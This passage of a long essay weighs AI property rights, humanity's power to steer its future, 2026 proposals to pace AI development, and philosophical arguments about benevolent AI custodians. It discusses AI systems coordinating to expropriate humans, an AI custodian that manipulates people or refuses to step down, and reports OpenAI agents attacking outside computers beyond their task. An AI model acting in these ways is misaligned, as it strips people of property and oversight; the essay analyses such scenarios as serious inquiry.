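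Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, under which the state seized industry and took food from peasants. He says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation caused only part of the collapse. The episode is also a warning for his argument, because Lenin expected Russia to be the greatest state in the world within half a year. He did not foresee the economic damage, so it did not deter him from seizing owners' property.

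Daniel Filan (2026) raised a different objection when he interviewed Assadi in episode 48 of his podcast, AXRP. He argued that Alaskans work and invest, whereas humans in this future would produce nothing, and AI systems could take property from those who produce nothing without alarming those who produce something. Assadi answered that today's productive AI will itself become obsolete when better systems arrive, so an AI with savings would not want a rule that lets others take everything from the obsolete. He also asked why humans couldn't upgrade too if AI systems could avoid obsolescence through endless upgrades. Filan thought AI would probably be easier to upgrade, partly because engineers can inspect its parts and record how they trained it.

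Assadi's answer works only if AI systems see what happens to humans as a precedent for themselves. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a post that examines Hanson's claim, explains why they might not. An obvious dividing line helps everyone on one side combine against the other and gives them a natural place to stop. The United States drew such a line in 1865, when it rightly abolished slavery without paying most slaveholders, and private ownership of land and factories survived. AI systems might think they could draw a line around humans just as safely. The post therefore recommends a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures, all under the same law, so that no clear line exists.

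The 2024 University of Oxford lecture *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* suggested that humans need general rules partly because they have limited memories, are prone to bias and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limitations would have less reason to value the rule of law. If AI systems could coordinate easily, they could also more easily organise the kind of robbery that Hanson thinks is too costly.

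Assadi accepts that his argument fails if AI systems coordinate perfectly or if a single system suddenly overtakes everyone else, since that system would have nobody to fear. In early January 2026, his personal estimate of the chance that AI improving its own software would cause an explosion in AI capabilities was 5–10%. Even 5% is a large risk to take with everyone's freedom. He considers the British colonisation of Tasmania the most plausible case of a total expropriation that benefited those who carried it out. The colonists and the Tasmanians had no shared legal system. A man selling ice cream on a beach is safe from Amazon, which is vastly more powerful, because the same law covers them both. Assadi's argument is strongest for a slow transition in which many kinds of AI join human institutions.

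### Whether human wealth would keep pace

Turner also asked whether humans would earn as much on their capital as AI systems would on theirs. Suppose humans own 90% of the world's wealth and AI systems own 10%, and neither spends any of it. If human wealth grows by 10% a year and AI wealth by 15%, then after 50 years humans are 117 times as rich as they were at the start but own about half of the world's wealth. After 100 years, they are nearly 14,000 times as rich and own less than 10%.

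Barnett's argument requires only that human wealth grow. If AI makes food and medicine cheap, the florist can live well on a shrinking share of total wealth. But the supply of land in central Montevideo can barely grow, and her share affects whether she can outbid a data centre developer for the land under her shop.

In a discussion of Salib and Goldstein's *AI rights for human safety*, a reader asked whether AI systems with property rights would end up owning everything. One of the two replied that much depends on whether humans keep an advantage at producing something. This could be a comparative advantage: AI might be better at every task but so valuable elsewhere that it would make sense to leave some tasks to humans. People would then have work, but it might not pay enough to live on. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse,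 possibly below what a person needs to survive.

They still think most people would become much richer, through investments, rents and government payments. They calculate that if automation multiplied American output by ten and tax revenues rose in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult over $150,000 a year on average. The three wrote this for Mechanize, whose stated goal is to bring about such a future as soon as possible.

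They compare humanity's position to that of Qatar's citizens, who make up 6% of the workforce and receive generous pensions while migrants do most of the work. But the migrants are not eligible for most of Qatar's welfare benefits. If AI systems earned and kept wages, as Assadi proposes, they would own much of the new wealth, and humans would have to get their share from their own assets or from taxes on AI.

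Many people have few assets, and Trammell and Ho (2026) warn in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that these people could not support themselves if they lose their jobs to AGI. Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that ordinary savers also have trouble investing in private AI companies that are open to very rich investors. He concludes that if work is fully automated and fortunes pass intact between generations, a global and highly progressive tax on capital may be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

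Most people's freedom would then depend on redistribution. Barnett and colleagues are optimistic because countries have spent more on welfare as they grew richer, and developed countries now spend between 15% and 35% of national income on it. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht describes a more pessimistic view, that people won their rights because they could strike or revolt and would lose them once governments no longer needed workers. The rise in welfare spending is consistent with both views, because governments needed workers throughout that period.

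### Who would amend the law

The florist could lose her shop without anyone breaking the law. If her city taxes land according to what it could earn in its best use, and a data centre could earn a hundred times more on her site than she does, the tax will rise until she has to sell. AI owners are subject to the same tax, so they would have no special reason to see it as the start of a campaign of robbery. Kulveit argues in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* that economists often miss such possibilities because they tend to assume that the basic structure of society will survive AGI.

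Rights also need updating when technology changes. A law against opening people's letters doesn't cover a device that can infer their thoughts from across the street. Someone would have to extend the law to keep the florist as free as she was.

Salib and Goldstein think that AI systems probably don't need political rights to keep the peace. If humans alone made the law, Hanson's worry about newcomers with votes would not arise. But humans would then keep a good deal of collective self-determination, so this arrangement would not show that individual freedom alone is enough. If AI systems made the law, the florist's freedom would depend on their continuing to care about it or benefit from it. A constitution that no one could change would remove that risk, but it would also preserve its drafters' mistakes, just as property law frozen in 1800 would have kept protecting slaveholders.

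Defenders of the view can reply that the florist already lives under laws written by strangers and interpreted by judges she never chose, and that an AI court might update her rights more wisely. But human judges and legislators have bodies and families like hers, and they usually live under the laws they make. Large numbers of voters can also remove a government that stops protecting them. Without these safeguards, she would have to trust the AI indefinitely. To keep them, people would need some joint power over the law, but not necessarily over everything else. For example, they could control the courts, taxes and basic rights while AI systems decided whether to settle other planets.

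## The view that humanity must keep the power to steer its future

People who put steering first would not want to leave the settlement of other planets to AI systems. Settlement could determine who owns most of the solar system and which rules its inhabitants live under, and later generations might be unable to undo the result. The florist in Montevideo could keep her shop, friends and religion, but on this view she would still have lost something important, because neither she nor anyone else could correct the AI systems' plan if it turned out to be a mistake.

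People hold this view for two reasons. The instrumental reason is that only a civilisation that can change course can correct its errors and avoid lock-in, a state of affairs that later people can no longer change. The intrinsic reason is that deciding its own future is part of what makes humanity's future worth having. The two can conflict in the custodian case: if people could be sure that the AI would always correct mistakes better than they do, the instrumental reason would favour leaving the large decisions to it, and only the intrinsic reason would count against doing so.

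### Existential security and the long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a detailed version of the instrumental argument in *The Precipice* (2020). He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen through extinction or through a bad society from which humanity could never recover. Ord puts the chance of such a catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six and thinks the largest source of risk is AI that doesn't share human aims.

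Toby Ord argues that humanity should first reach existential security, in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have about a 16% chance of getting through the next thousand years. If people instead halved it each century, they would have about a 70% chance of *never* suffering an existential catastrophe. Somebody therefore has to keep reducing the risk as new technologies appear. A family can't do this for itself, however free it is, because its safety depends on laboratories and armies it doesn't control.

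A secure humanity could begin what Ord calls the long reflection. People would take as long as they needed, perhaps centuries, to work out what kind of future would be best, and would avoid irreversible steps in the meantime. Humanity could last for millions of years, so waiting a few centuries would be a small loss compared with choosing badly. The argument depends on how likely people are to be wrong now. If the governments of 1890 had fixed the world's constitutions for good, almost no women could vote in national elections today, and people in 2026 probably have blind spots too.

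Ord also sorts permanent dystopias by who wants them. In some, nobody wants the world they live in, but the way society works prevents them from changing it together, as in the drift case. In others, a small group wants that world and forces it on everyone else, as in the ruler case. People may also want a world that falls far short of what they could have had, which could happen under a custodian if they were content and never learned of the alternatives.

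Hanson objected in 2021 that a long reflection would need a powerful world government to restrain everyone, and that humanity might never get out of it. Ord can answer that people would need to avoid only irreversible steps, but someone would still have to decide which steps were irreversible and stop anyone who disagreed. The philosopher William MacAskill, who also favours a long reflection, describes a related difficulty in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). To keep humanity's options open, people may have to lock in some institutions, such as those that protect free debate.

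### The singleton and the evolutionary future

One arrangement that could restrain everyone is a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. It could be a world democracy, a dictatorship or an AI, and it could leave most matters to individuals.

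A singleton appeals to people who want humanity to steer its future because it could end the races behind the drift case, for example by banning every country from putting AI in command of its army. But the definition of a singleton doesn't specify who steers. There is a singleton in both the custodian and ruler cases, but not in the drift case. Bostrom recognised that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad.

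Assadi (2025), in *Will humanity choose its future?*, calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. One of his precedents is the rise of agriculture. Many early farmers probably worked harder and ate worse than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farming groups grew and took over their neighbours' territory.

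Assadi thinks that a world government, strong coordination between states, or a strong advantage for defenders could each in principle prevent an evolutionary future, and he finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid one without any of them. An advantage for defenders differs from the other two because it would let the people of a country choose their own direction without giving humanity as a whole a way to choose one. If defence were cheap enough, a small country could refuse to automate its government without fearing invasion by a neighbour that had grown faster.

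Agriculture is also evidence for the other side, since farming eventually made cities, medicine and a population of eight billion possible. A direction that nobody chose can turn out well. Hear This Idea's interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* covers whether an evolutionary future would be an existential catastrophe at all. It also covers the "dreamtime", Hanson's name for the present period, in which many people are rich enough to live by customs that don't help them compete. If competition became harsher, groups that spent less on leisure or on caring for the old might displace those that spent more. The example of farming is less reassuring about that, because people gained from farming partly by becoming rich enough to escape such pressure.

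The AI property rights that Assadi later argued for would protect what individual humans own, but they would not by themselves prevent an evolutionary future. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, which the research organisation Forethought published in January 2026, he and MacAskill argue that people can improve the long-run future by influencing which values and institutions become locked in, as well as by preventing existential catastrophes. Their argument strengthens the instrumental case for steering, because a future may fall far short of the best one without being a catastrophe in Ord's sense.

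### The intrinsic argument and the Culture

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined something close to the custodian case in several novels about a society called the Culture. Its people have no use for money, have plenty of room on vast artificial worlds, and live almost entirely as they please. AIs called Minds, far more intelligent than any human, run the civilisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, opens *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) with a passage from Banks's *Consider Phlebas* in which the Culture can meet every reasonable demand from its own resources except the wish not to feel useless. Some citizens satisfy this wish by helping other civilisations, but the Minds direct that work too.

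Yudkowsky complains that humans are no longer the main characters in their own civilisation. The Minds treat them well, but their presence leaves humans without an important part in what happens next. He also asks why the humans don't grow in intelligence until they become Minds themselves. He would prefer that the first very powerful AI not be a person, partly so that humanity does not immediately acquire a superior and partly to avoid a decision that nobody could reverse. The post is a sequel to *Can't Unbirth a Child*.

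The complaint combines two losses, and only one of them concerns steering. If humans voted on every large question in the Culture while the Minds made all the discoveries and wrote the best music, humans would steer, but many might still feel useless. If an AI without feelings made all the large decisions, humans would have no superior person above them, but they still would not steer. Yudkowsky's preference for an AI that is not a person therefore does not by itself secure collective self-determination.

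A thought experiment can separate the intrinsic value of steering from feelings of usefulness. Two worlds each decide to leave Mars untouched. In one, people argue about it for twenty years and then vote. In the other, an AI correctly predicts how they would have voted and puts the decision into effect at once. People are equally happy in both worlds, and Mars stays the same. Anyone who still thinks the first world is better accepts that steering has intrinsic value. Bostrom offers some support in *Deep Utopia* (2024), where he suggests that some purposes would survive perfect technology because it matters that people do the thing themselves. Writing a constitution is a possible example, since even an excellent one from an AI would not be one that people had written.

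The florist could object that she would lose very little, because her vote has never decided anything. One answer is that people can value belonging to a group that acts, even when their own part in it is tiny. Many people who never vaccinated anyone take some pride in humanity's eradication of smallpox. This answer assumes that humanity can act as a group, which philosophers dispute.

A harder problem is deciding how much steering matters compared with other goods. If a custodian's decisions would save a million lives a year that human governments wouldn't, few people would think that voting mattered more. If the intrinsic argument is right, giving up those decisions is a real loss, but the benefits could still outweigh it. The case for putting steering first therefore rests mainly on the instrumental reason, and on doubt that anyone could verify that a custodian was wise before it was too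 late to dismiss it.

### The appeals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, after which AI could develop faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

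They wanted the ability to slow down, whether or not anyone used it. They wrote that "industry, government, and society at large" might need the option to buy time, but did not specify which of these would decide whether to use it. Ordinary people were included only as members of society at large.

On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on AI companies to coordinate the pace of AI development, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They thought this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Although they had been elected to make rules, they were asking private companies to restrain themselves.

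Amodei proposed a plan on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for urgency. AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers that were unrelated to their task. He wants companies to slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up. His plan has three steps, each with different people in charge:

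- Each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether it kept its safety commitments, and Anthropic promised to start at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult.
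- The United States and other democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that slower progress would leave more time for public deliberation. In the three steps, though, companies and governments set the pace. People in democracies could influence their governments through elections, but people in China could not vote theirs out.

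Companies that agreed to slow down together without the government's help might break the law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that American competition law could treat such an agreement as a conspiracy between rivals to restrict output. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reported that Dario Amodei had asked for a waiver so that rivals could discuss joint limits. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that pacing would favour established companies, including Amodei's own. But it also quotes him as saying that the most effective method is to regulate all leading American AI companies, because that would bind those unwilling to cooperate.

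In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that evaluators could do much without that regulation. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it. Evaluators who depended on a company's goodwill, and perhaps hoped to work there, could end up like the auditors who failed to stop fraud at Enron.

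An agreement with China to limit the speed of AI development would be hard to verify. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the four levels of agreement that Amodei proposes, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. He models a limit on how fast AI improves itself on the treaties that limited American and Soviet missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where AI is training its successor looks much like one where AI is answering users' questions. Until someone develops a reliable way to check, neither country would know whether the other was keeping to the agreed speed.

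On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a larger role for lawmakers in the decision and outlined principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that these included safety tests, with government authority to block unsafe models, and safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing further. After training a powerful new model, a company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop a successor. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Congress would set the wait and a qualified agency could extend it.

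Under this plan, Americans would have a real but indirect say and, in Constant's terms, would keep the power to dismiss the steward. They elect Congress, which could tighten or repeal the law. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to go further in most areas and that companies should remain liable when their carelessness causes harm. Voters could therefore also act through their state, and injured people could sue.

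The florist would have none of these powers, even though the models American companies build also affect her. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes letting a body with wider legitimacy restrict the most dangerous systems, with the United Nations working with regional organisations and independent assessors. Uruguay would then have a voice, but governments that their own people cannot remove would have one too.

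Another gap concerns the officials who would block models and extend the wait. Freedom Bunker reported that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials. Elections are one check on officials, but an indirect one when they work for an agency whose decisions few voters can follow.

Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and barred each new leading model from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Google had released four leading models since mid-October, so progress in the field continued during Anthropic's delay. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. She reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving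 too fast. The pace of AI therefore already looks a little like the drift case, although the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the American government could, with almost no preparation, require companies to slow down.

Amodei's proposals would mainly let people control the speed of AI development, which is only part of steering their future. He calls stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have instead proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. An electorate that could only slow AI development would have less collective self-determination than one that could also decide not to build superintelligent AI.

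### Why steering alone is not enough

Suppose a government acquires everything it needs to pace AI development, including inspectors in every AI company, the power to stop a training run, and an agreement with its rivals. Its leader then uses these powers to ensure that companies build only AI loyal to him, and he cancels the next election. In this case, the ruler case, humanity still steers its future, but only through the leader.

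*AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that the institutions needed to enforce a global pause would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny to an unacceptable level. Enforcement might also involve close surveillance. The risk depends on the design, and a pause that Congress can repeal is much less dangerous than a world police force. But someone who cared only about whether humanity can steer its future would have no reason to prefer the safer design unless it also made that steering more reliable.

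The intrinsic reason for steering gives little support to letting one man decide where civilisation goes, because the other eight billion people would have no more control over their future than the citizens of the Culture have over theirs.

Defenders of steering can reply that lost freedom may return as long as the future is open to change. Spain, for example, held free elections in 1977, two years after the death of General Franco, who had ruled as a dictator since 1939. But a civilisation that lost its power to change course might lose it forever, and its people's freedoms could then erode with no way to restore them. On this reasoning, humanity should protect that power first, even if that means giving up some freedom, because it can use the power to restore the freedom later.

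The reply depends on who can do the revising. A ruler who can change every law can revise the future himself, but people who have lost their freedom also need a way to change it. People in past dictatorships had a way because their rulers grew old and depended on other humans. When about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in October 1989, the East German security forces did not shoot, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. AI soldiers that always obeyed would shoot if ordered to, and a ruler could instruct them to keep enforcing his laws after his death. He would then have the first of the powers that Bostrom attributes to a singleton, which is the ability to prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

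The reply also fails if the ruler uses AI to shape what people want until nobody asks for the lost freedoms back. People might then keep a formal right to change the law but never use it.

Even when freedom returns, it comes too late for some people. A Spaniard who was 20 when Franco won the civil war was 56 when Franco died, and many on the losing side did not live that long. If humanity lasts a million years, 36 years are a tiny part of its history, but they were most of that Spaniard's adult life.

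## The view that each goal needs the other

In ordinary politics, people usually gain or lose free elections and secure rights together. Spaniards under Franco, for example, had neither. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that individual autonomy and collective self-determination are each incomplete without the other, even when the people in power behave well. If they are right, people under an AI custodian lack something that matters to them as individuals, however kindly it treats them, and a ruler who silences everyone else can't claim to choose humanity's future on its behalf.

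### Habermas on private and public autonomy

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds in *Sobre el nexe intern entre Estat de dret i democràcia* (1997) that private and public autonomy presuppose each other. Private autonomy consists of the legal rights that let a person live as she sees fit, including the right to say no to others. It is narrower than individual autonomy, because someone could have all these rights and still pursue aims that an advertiser had planted in her. Public autonomy is citizens' power to make their laws together, which is a large part of collective self-determination.

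Habermas developed the argument at length in *Between Facts and Norms*, which appeared in German in 1992. The philosopher Kenneth Baynes explains it in Logos' *Habermas’s Case for Democracy*. Its main steps are roughly these:

1. Large modern societies need law to coordinate millions of strangers, and modern law works by giving people individual rights.
2. People in these societies disagree about religion and morality, so no higher authority that everyone recognises can make the law legitimate.
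3. When people challenge a rule in everyday life, they expect others to defend it with reasons. Citizens who regard each other as free and equal must therefore be able to justify their laws to one another.
4. They can do so only by debating and making the laws together, so private autonomy needs public autonomy.
5. Their debates are likely to produce reasonable laws only if everyone is free to speak, organise and disagree, so public autonomy needs private autonomy.

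The fifth step is easier to accept, since a vote means little if people can't criticise the government before it. The fourth is more controversial. Habermas defends it by arguing that the content of rights isn't settled in advance. Nearly everyone agrees that the law should treat like cases alike, but that principle doesn't settle which cases are alike. In 1976 the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer's disability insurance could leave out pregnancy without discriminating against women, because it covered women for every risk that it covered for men. Many women disagreed, and after they and their allies campaigned against the ruling, Congress changed the law in 1978. The right to equal treatment was already law before the ruling, but what it required of employers became clearer when the people it was meant to protect argued about it in public.

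Habermas also used feminist politics to illustrate his view. He thought a state that leaves people alone and one that compensates them for disadvantages both focus too much on private autonomy. People also need an equal chance to take part in deciding what counts as a disadvantage.

The fourth and fifth steps seem circular. Citizens need rights before they can legitimately make law, but somebody has to make law before anyone has legal rights. Habermas answers that making a constitution is a process that never ends. The men who wrote the American constitution in 1787 gave no vote to women or enslaved people, and later generations used what freedoms they had to win more. This is a good answer for a society that can still amend its laws, but it would not help people under a custodian, because they would have to live with whatever mistakes the AI declined to correct.

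### Whether liberty needs participation

Hong Kong in the 1980s is a difficult case for Habermas's view that private and public autonomy need each other. London appointed the governor, and voters did not directly elect any member of the legislature until 1991. Yet residents could start businesses, criticise officials in the press and sue the government in independent courts. They had much private autonomy but very little public autonomy, like the subjects of Isaiah Berlin's liberal-minded despot. An AI custodian could protect liberty better than the governor did, since it would not take bribes and London could not recall it.

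Habermas's defenders can accept that these liberties were real but object that judges and officials, many of them from Britain, decided what the liberties covered, and that a resident who disagreed could only try to persuade them. Residents also had little say when Britain and China agreed in 1984 on the terms of Hong Kong's return to Chinese rule, or when Beijing imposed a security law in 2020 that took away much of the freedom to criticise. But this second point is about whether liberty lasts, and a custodian's defenders may assume that it would.

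They can also use part of Habermas's theory to support their view. As Logos explains, he thought that democratic decisions are legitimate mainly because a well-designed process can be expected to produce reasonable results, and only secondarily because they express what the majority wants. A superintelligence might produce more reasonable results than any parliament. Habermas would reply that the reasons have to start with citizens and influence the government, not the other way round. Whether this reply works depends on the kind of question. A doctor can find the right dose of a drug without consulting the patient's neighbours, but a fair answer to how much noise the neighbours should put up with depends partly on what they are willing to accept once they have heard each other out. If an AI could predict that answer, Habermas's reply would have to rest on the intrinsic value of steering.

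Public debate can also lose its value while people go on voting. In his last writings, Habermas worried about profit-driven media platforms that no longer follow journalistic standards. If a few powerful companies shape public opinion, a government that follows public opinion ends up following the companies. Similarly, a custodian that chose what everyone read could decide the result of every referendum it obeyed.

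Even if Habermas is right, his argument shows only that people must share in making the laws that define their rights. A custodian could leave those laws to human parliaments while deciding by itself whether to settle Mars. To object, people need a reason to think a group can be wronged when others run its affairs, even if nobody violates its members' rights.

### What was wrong with colonial rule

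Colonialism is a useful test because colonial governments often claimed to rule for the benefit of people who had no say. Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, compares three explanations of why colonial peoples were entitled to independence. She does not discuss AI, so the applications to the custodian case that follow are extrapolations from her accounts.

On the **instrumentalist account**, colonial rule was wrong because the rulers were unjust. In the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium owned until 1908, officials held families hostage until the men brought in enough rubber, and up to half the inhabitants died. We can condemn this without a theory of self-determination. But colonial governments also reformed. From 1919 the League of Nations required some colonial powers to report each year on how they governed, and a commission investigated abuses. If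 reforms like these had fully succeeded, an instrumentalist would have had no objection left to colonial rule. Stilz thinks most people would still object, because they want to be "makers" as well as "takers". Takers benefit from good institutions, while makers decide together how to order their common life.

A custodian that protects everyone's basic rights passes the instrumentalist test, because by assumption it governs well. An instrumentalist could worry only that it might govern badly later.

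On the **democratic account**, colonial rule was wrong because its subjects could not vote, which marked them as inferior. Stilz tests this with an imaginary case in which France overthrew the Libyan dictator Muammar Qaddafi in 2011, annexed Libya, and gave every Libyan the same rights as a French citizen, including the vote. Each Libyan would then have had as much electoral influence as people in many large democracies, but Stilz thinks the Libyans would still have had a claim to their own country. A referendum on the annexation across both countries would not have removed that claim, because the far more numerous French could have outvoted them. Having a vote did not reconcile the Irish or the Algerians to similar unions, although Ireland elected members of the British Parliament from 1801 until it became independent in 1922, and France gave all adult Algerians full citizenship in the 1950s.

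The custodian fails the democratic test because humans have no vote on its large decisions. It could pass if AI systems became citizens and voted alongside humans on every large decision, with one vote each, but many people would find this change unsatisfactory. If there were a hundred AI systems for every human, humans would lose whenever the AI systems agreed. Humanity would then be in the position of the Libyans, even though every human had an equal vote.

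Stilz prefers the **associative account**, on which colonial rule was wrong because its subjects could not see the government as something they were doing together. A state depends on ordinary people obeying the law, paying taxes, voting and cooperating with the police, usually without anyone forcing them. When they do this willingly, she argues, the state is their joint creation and has a value for them beyond the services it provides. Her account requires that the state protect basic rights, including security, subsistence and freedom of opinion, and that most citizens actually affirm their cooperation with each other.

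She compares citizens to members of a university department. She often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire, but she would feel disrespected if the dean overruled them, even if the dean appointed the person she had wanted. Citizens can care about their state in this way without being politically active. She herself skips college-wide faculty meetings but would be upset if her university had to merge with another. The state doesn't have to be fully democratic either, as long as people can form and express dissenting views.

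A people can come to affirm a state they were brought into unjustly. American plantation owners overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893, but when Hawaiians later voted on becoming an American state, more than nine in ten were in favour. Stilz takes this as a sign that they had come to affirm their place in the United States, though the evidence is weakened by the fact that the ballot did not offer independence. In other cases, past wrongs made affirmation impossible. Stilz compares some colonised peoples to a woman who still wants to leave her husband because of what he did before, even though he has stopped drinking and become kind.

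People might well affirm a custodian that had ended war and most diseases, and they would have no history of conquest to hold against it. The associative account still gives two reasons for doubt. First, affirmation counts only if it is authentic, so it would not count if the AI had manipulated people into it. Second, the value that Stilz describes comes from the citizens' own contributions. A custodian with its own factories, builders and police would not depend on anyone's taxes or obedience, so people could be grateful to it but would not have made it themselves.

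Some people would not mind this. Albert Einstein reportedly said that allegiance to a government was a business matter for him, like his relationship with a life insurance company. Stilz admits that if most people felt the same, objections to reformed colonial rule would be much weaker. But she expects most people would protest strongly against even a benevolent annexation. It is harder to guess whether they would protest against rule by an AI, since it would not be a foreign government.

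Stilz also considers cases where the two conditions conflict, such as when a colonial power protects basic rights but the people it rules would set up a repressive regime as soon as it left. She gives priority to rights and accepts that foreign rule can be legitimate for a while, as long as it prepares the people for independence as quickly as possible. She adds that the colonial power must not decide whether they are ready. Ideally, an impartial international body would do so.

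This could justify an AI custodian as a temporary trustee, for example after a nuclear war had destroyed most governments. But if the AI were more powerful than everyone else, no outside body could make it leave, and it would decide for itself whether it should.

### The argument that benign colonial rule is still wrong

Massimo Renzo (2019) makes the case against benign rule more directly in *Why Colonialism is Wrong*, arguing that colonial rule would be wrong however well the colonisers behaved, just as slavery is wrong however kind the master is. Like Stilz, he is writing about human rulers.

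Renzo begins with personal autonomy. People have an interest in shaping their own lives, and they live much of their lives with others. A couple who decide together how to raise their children are exercising this interest jointly. An outsider who forces them to raise the children differently wrongs both parents, even if one of them wanted that outcome, because the couple no longer made the decision together. Renzo thinks fellow citizens who are committed to making decisions together have the same kind of interest, so respecting a political community's choices is a way of respecting its members' autonomy.

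Renzo distinguishes between acting as a group and being the author of what the group does. A hypnotised person still acts intentionally, but the hypnotist has decided what she will do. Similarly, people in a colony may keep their institutions running by paying taxes, obeying the law and working with officials, while someone else decides what those institutions do. Having some influence over those decisions doesn't make them the authors. In 1926 the British governor of Tanganyika, Donald Cameron, set up a system of local authorities under traditional leaders, saying he wanted to bring local people into the government. Renzo argues that Britain would have wronged the people of Tanganyika even if the system had worked as Cameron hoped, because British decisions would still have significantly shaped their laws.

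By this standard, a custodian that consults people and usually follows their advice still wrongs them, just as a governor who listened to the chiefs wronged the people he ruled.

Renzo adds that a colonial power has the legal authority to control the colony, as well as the ability to do so. A country that rigs its neighbour's elections violates the neighbour's rights and owes it an apology. While a colonial power's authority lasts, the colony has no such right against it and can't sign treaties in its own name. A custodian whose authority was written into law would therefore wrong people as a colonial power does, while an AI that secretly controlled human parliaments would wrong them in a different way. AI advice is harder to classify. A parliament that passes whatever bills an AI drafts keeps its legal authority and can stop at any time, but after twenty years it would be odd to say its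 members had made the law themselves.

The political philosopher Laura Valentini argues that colonialism was wrong only because of the crimes that colonisers typically committed, since nobody has given a convincing account of any further wrong. On her view, a custodian that committed none of those crimes would not wrong people in some additional, colonial way. Renzo relies on the widespread intuition that it would. The example of the couple makes this intuition plausible, but a couple choose each other, share a home and talk every day, while most citizens of a large country never meet. Renzo also limits the wrong to people who are committed to deciding together. A French citizen without that commitment would not be wronged in this way if another country colonised France, and neither would someone with Einstein's attitude under a custodian.

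### Self-determination as a claim against hierarchy

Renzo argues from the autonomy of persons to the self-determination of groups. The philosopher Mike Gadomski thinks groups and persons are too different for self-determination to be a collective form of personal autonomy. In *Migration and the Point of Self-Determination*, he points out that everyone can tell where one person ends and another begins, whereas people often fight over who belongs to a nation. Large groups also find it hard to act on their members' will, and states often have intentions that their citizens don't share.

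He proposes that self-determination is mainly a claim against hierarchy between groups. He too relies on the history of decolonisation, drawing on the political theorist Adom Getachew. She found that anticolonial leaders in Africa and the Caribbean wanted more than states of their own. They planned regional federations and demanded more economic power and more equal representation in international bodies, because an independent country could still be dominated by richer ones.

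One could reply that hierarchy is bad because it prevents groups from governing themselves, which would still make collective autonomy the more basic value. Gadomski answers that unequal power is easier to identify than a collective will. He also warns that powerful states have granted limited self-rule in order to preserve the hierarchy. The American president Woodrow Wilson presented self-determination as a universal principle but opposed independence for peoples he considered unfit for it.

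Gadomski doesn't discuss AI either, but on his account a custodian would clearly be objectionable because one party would stand over everyone else, whether or not humanity has a single will. The account also gives reason to doubt the milder arrangement that Bales describes, in which humans govern Earth and AI systems control the rest of the galaxy. That arrangement could be a generous form of home rule and still leave humans permanently subordinate.

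The drift case is different because no group is in charge and there may be no hierarchy to oppose. Someone who values steering would see a serious loss here, but Gadomski's account leaves it out unless the owners of the most capable AI come to dominate everyone else.

His paper also raises a problem for the idea of a temporary trustee. In the 1970s, governments of former colonies asked for more control over their own resources and more say in international decisions. Many people in the West objected that undemocratic governments would use the extra power to violate human rights. Gadomski reports that a growing number of historians think this argument helped keep the former colonies subordinate, although many who made it were sincere. A trustee could be just as sincere in saying that humans weren't ready to have their power back.

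### Sparrow's argument that a friendly AI would be a master

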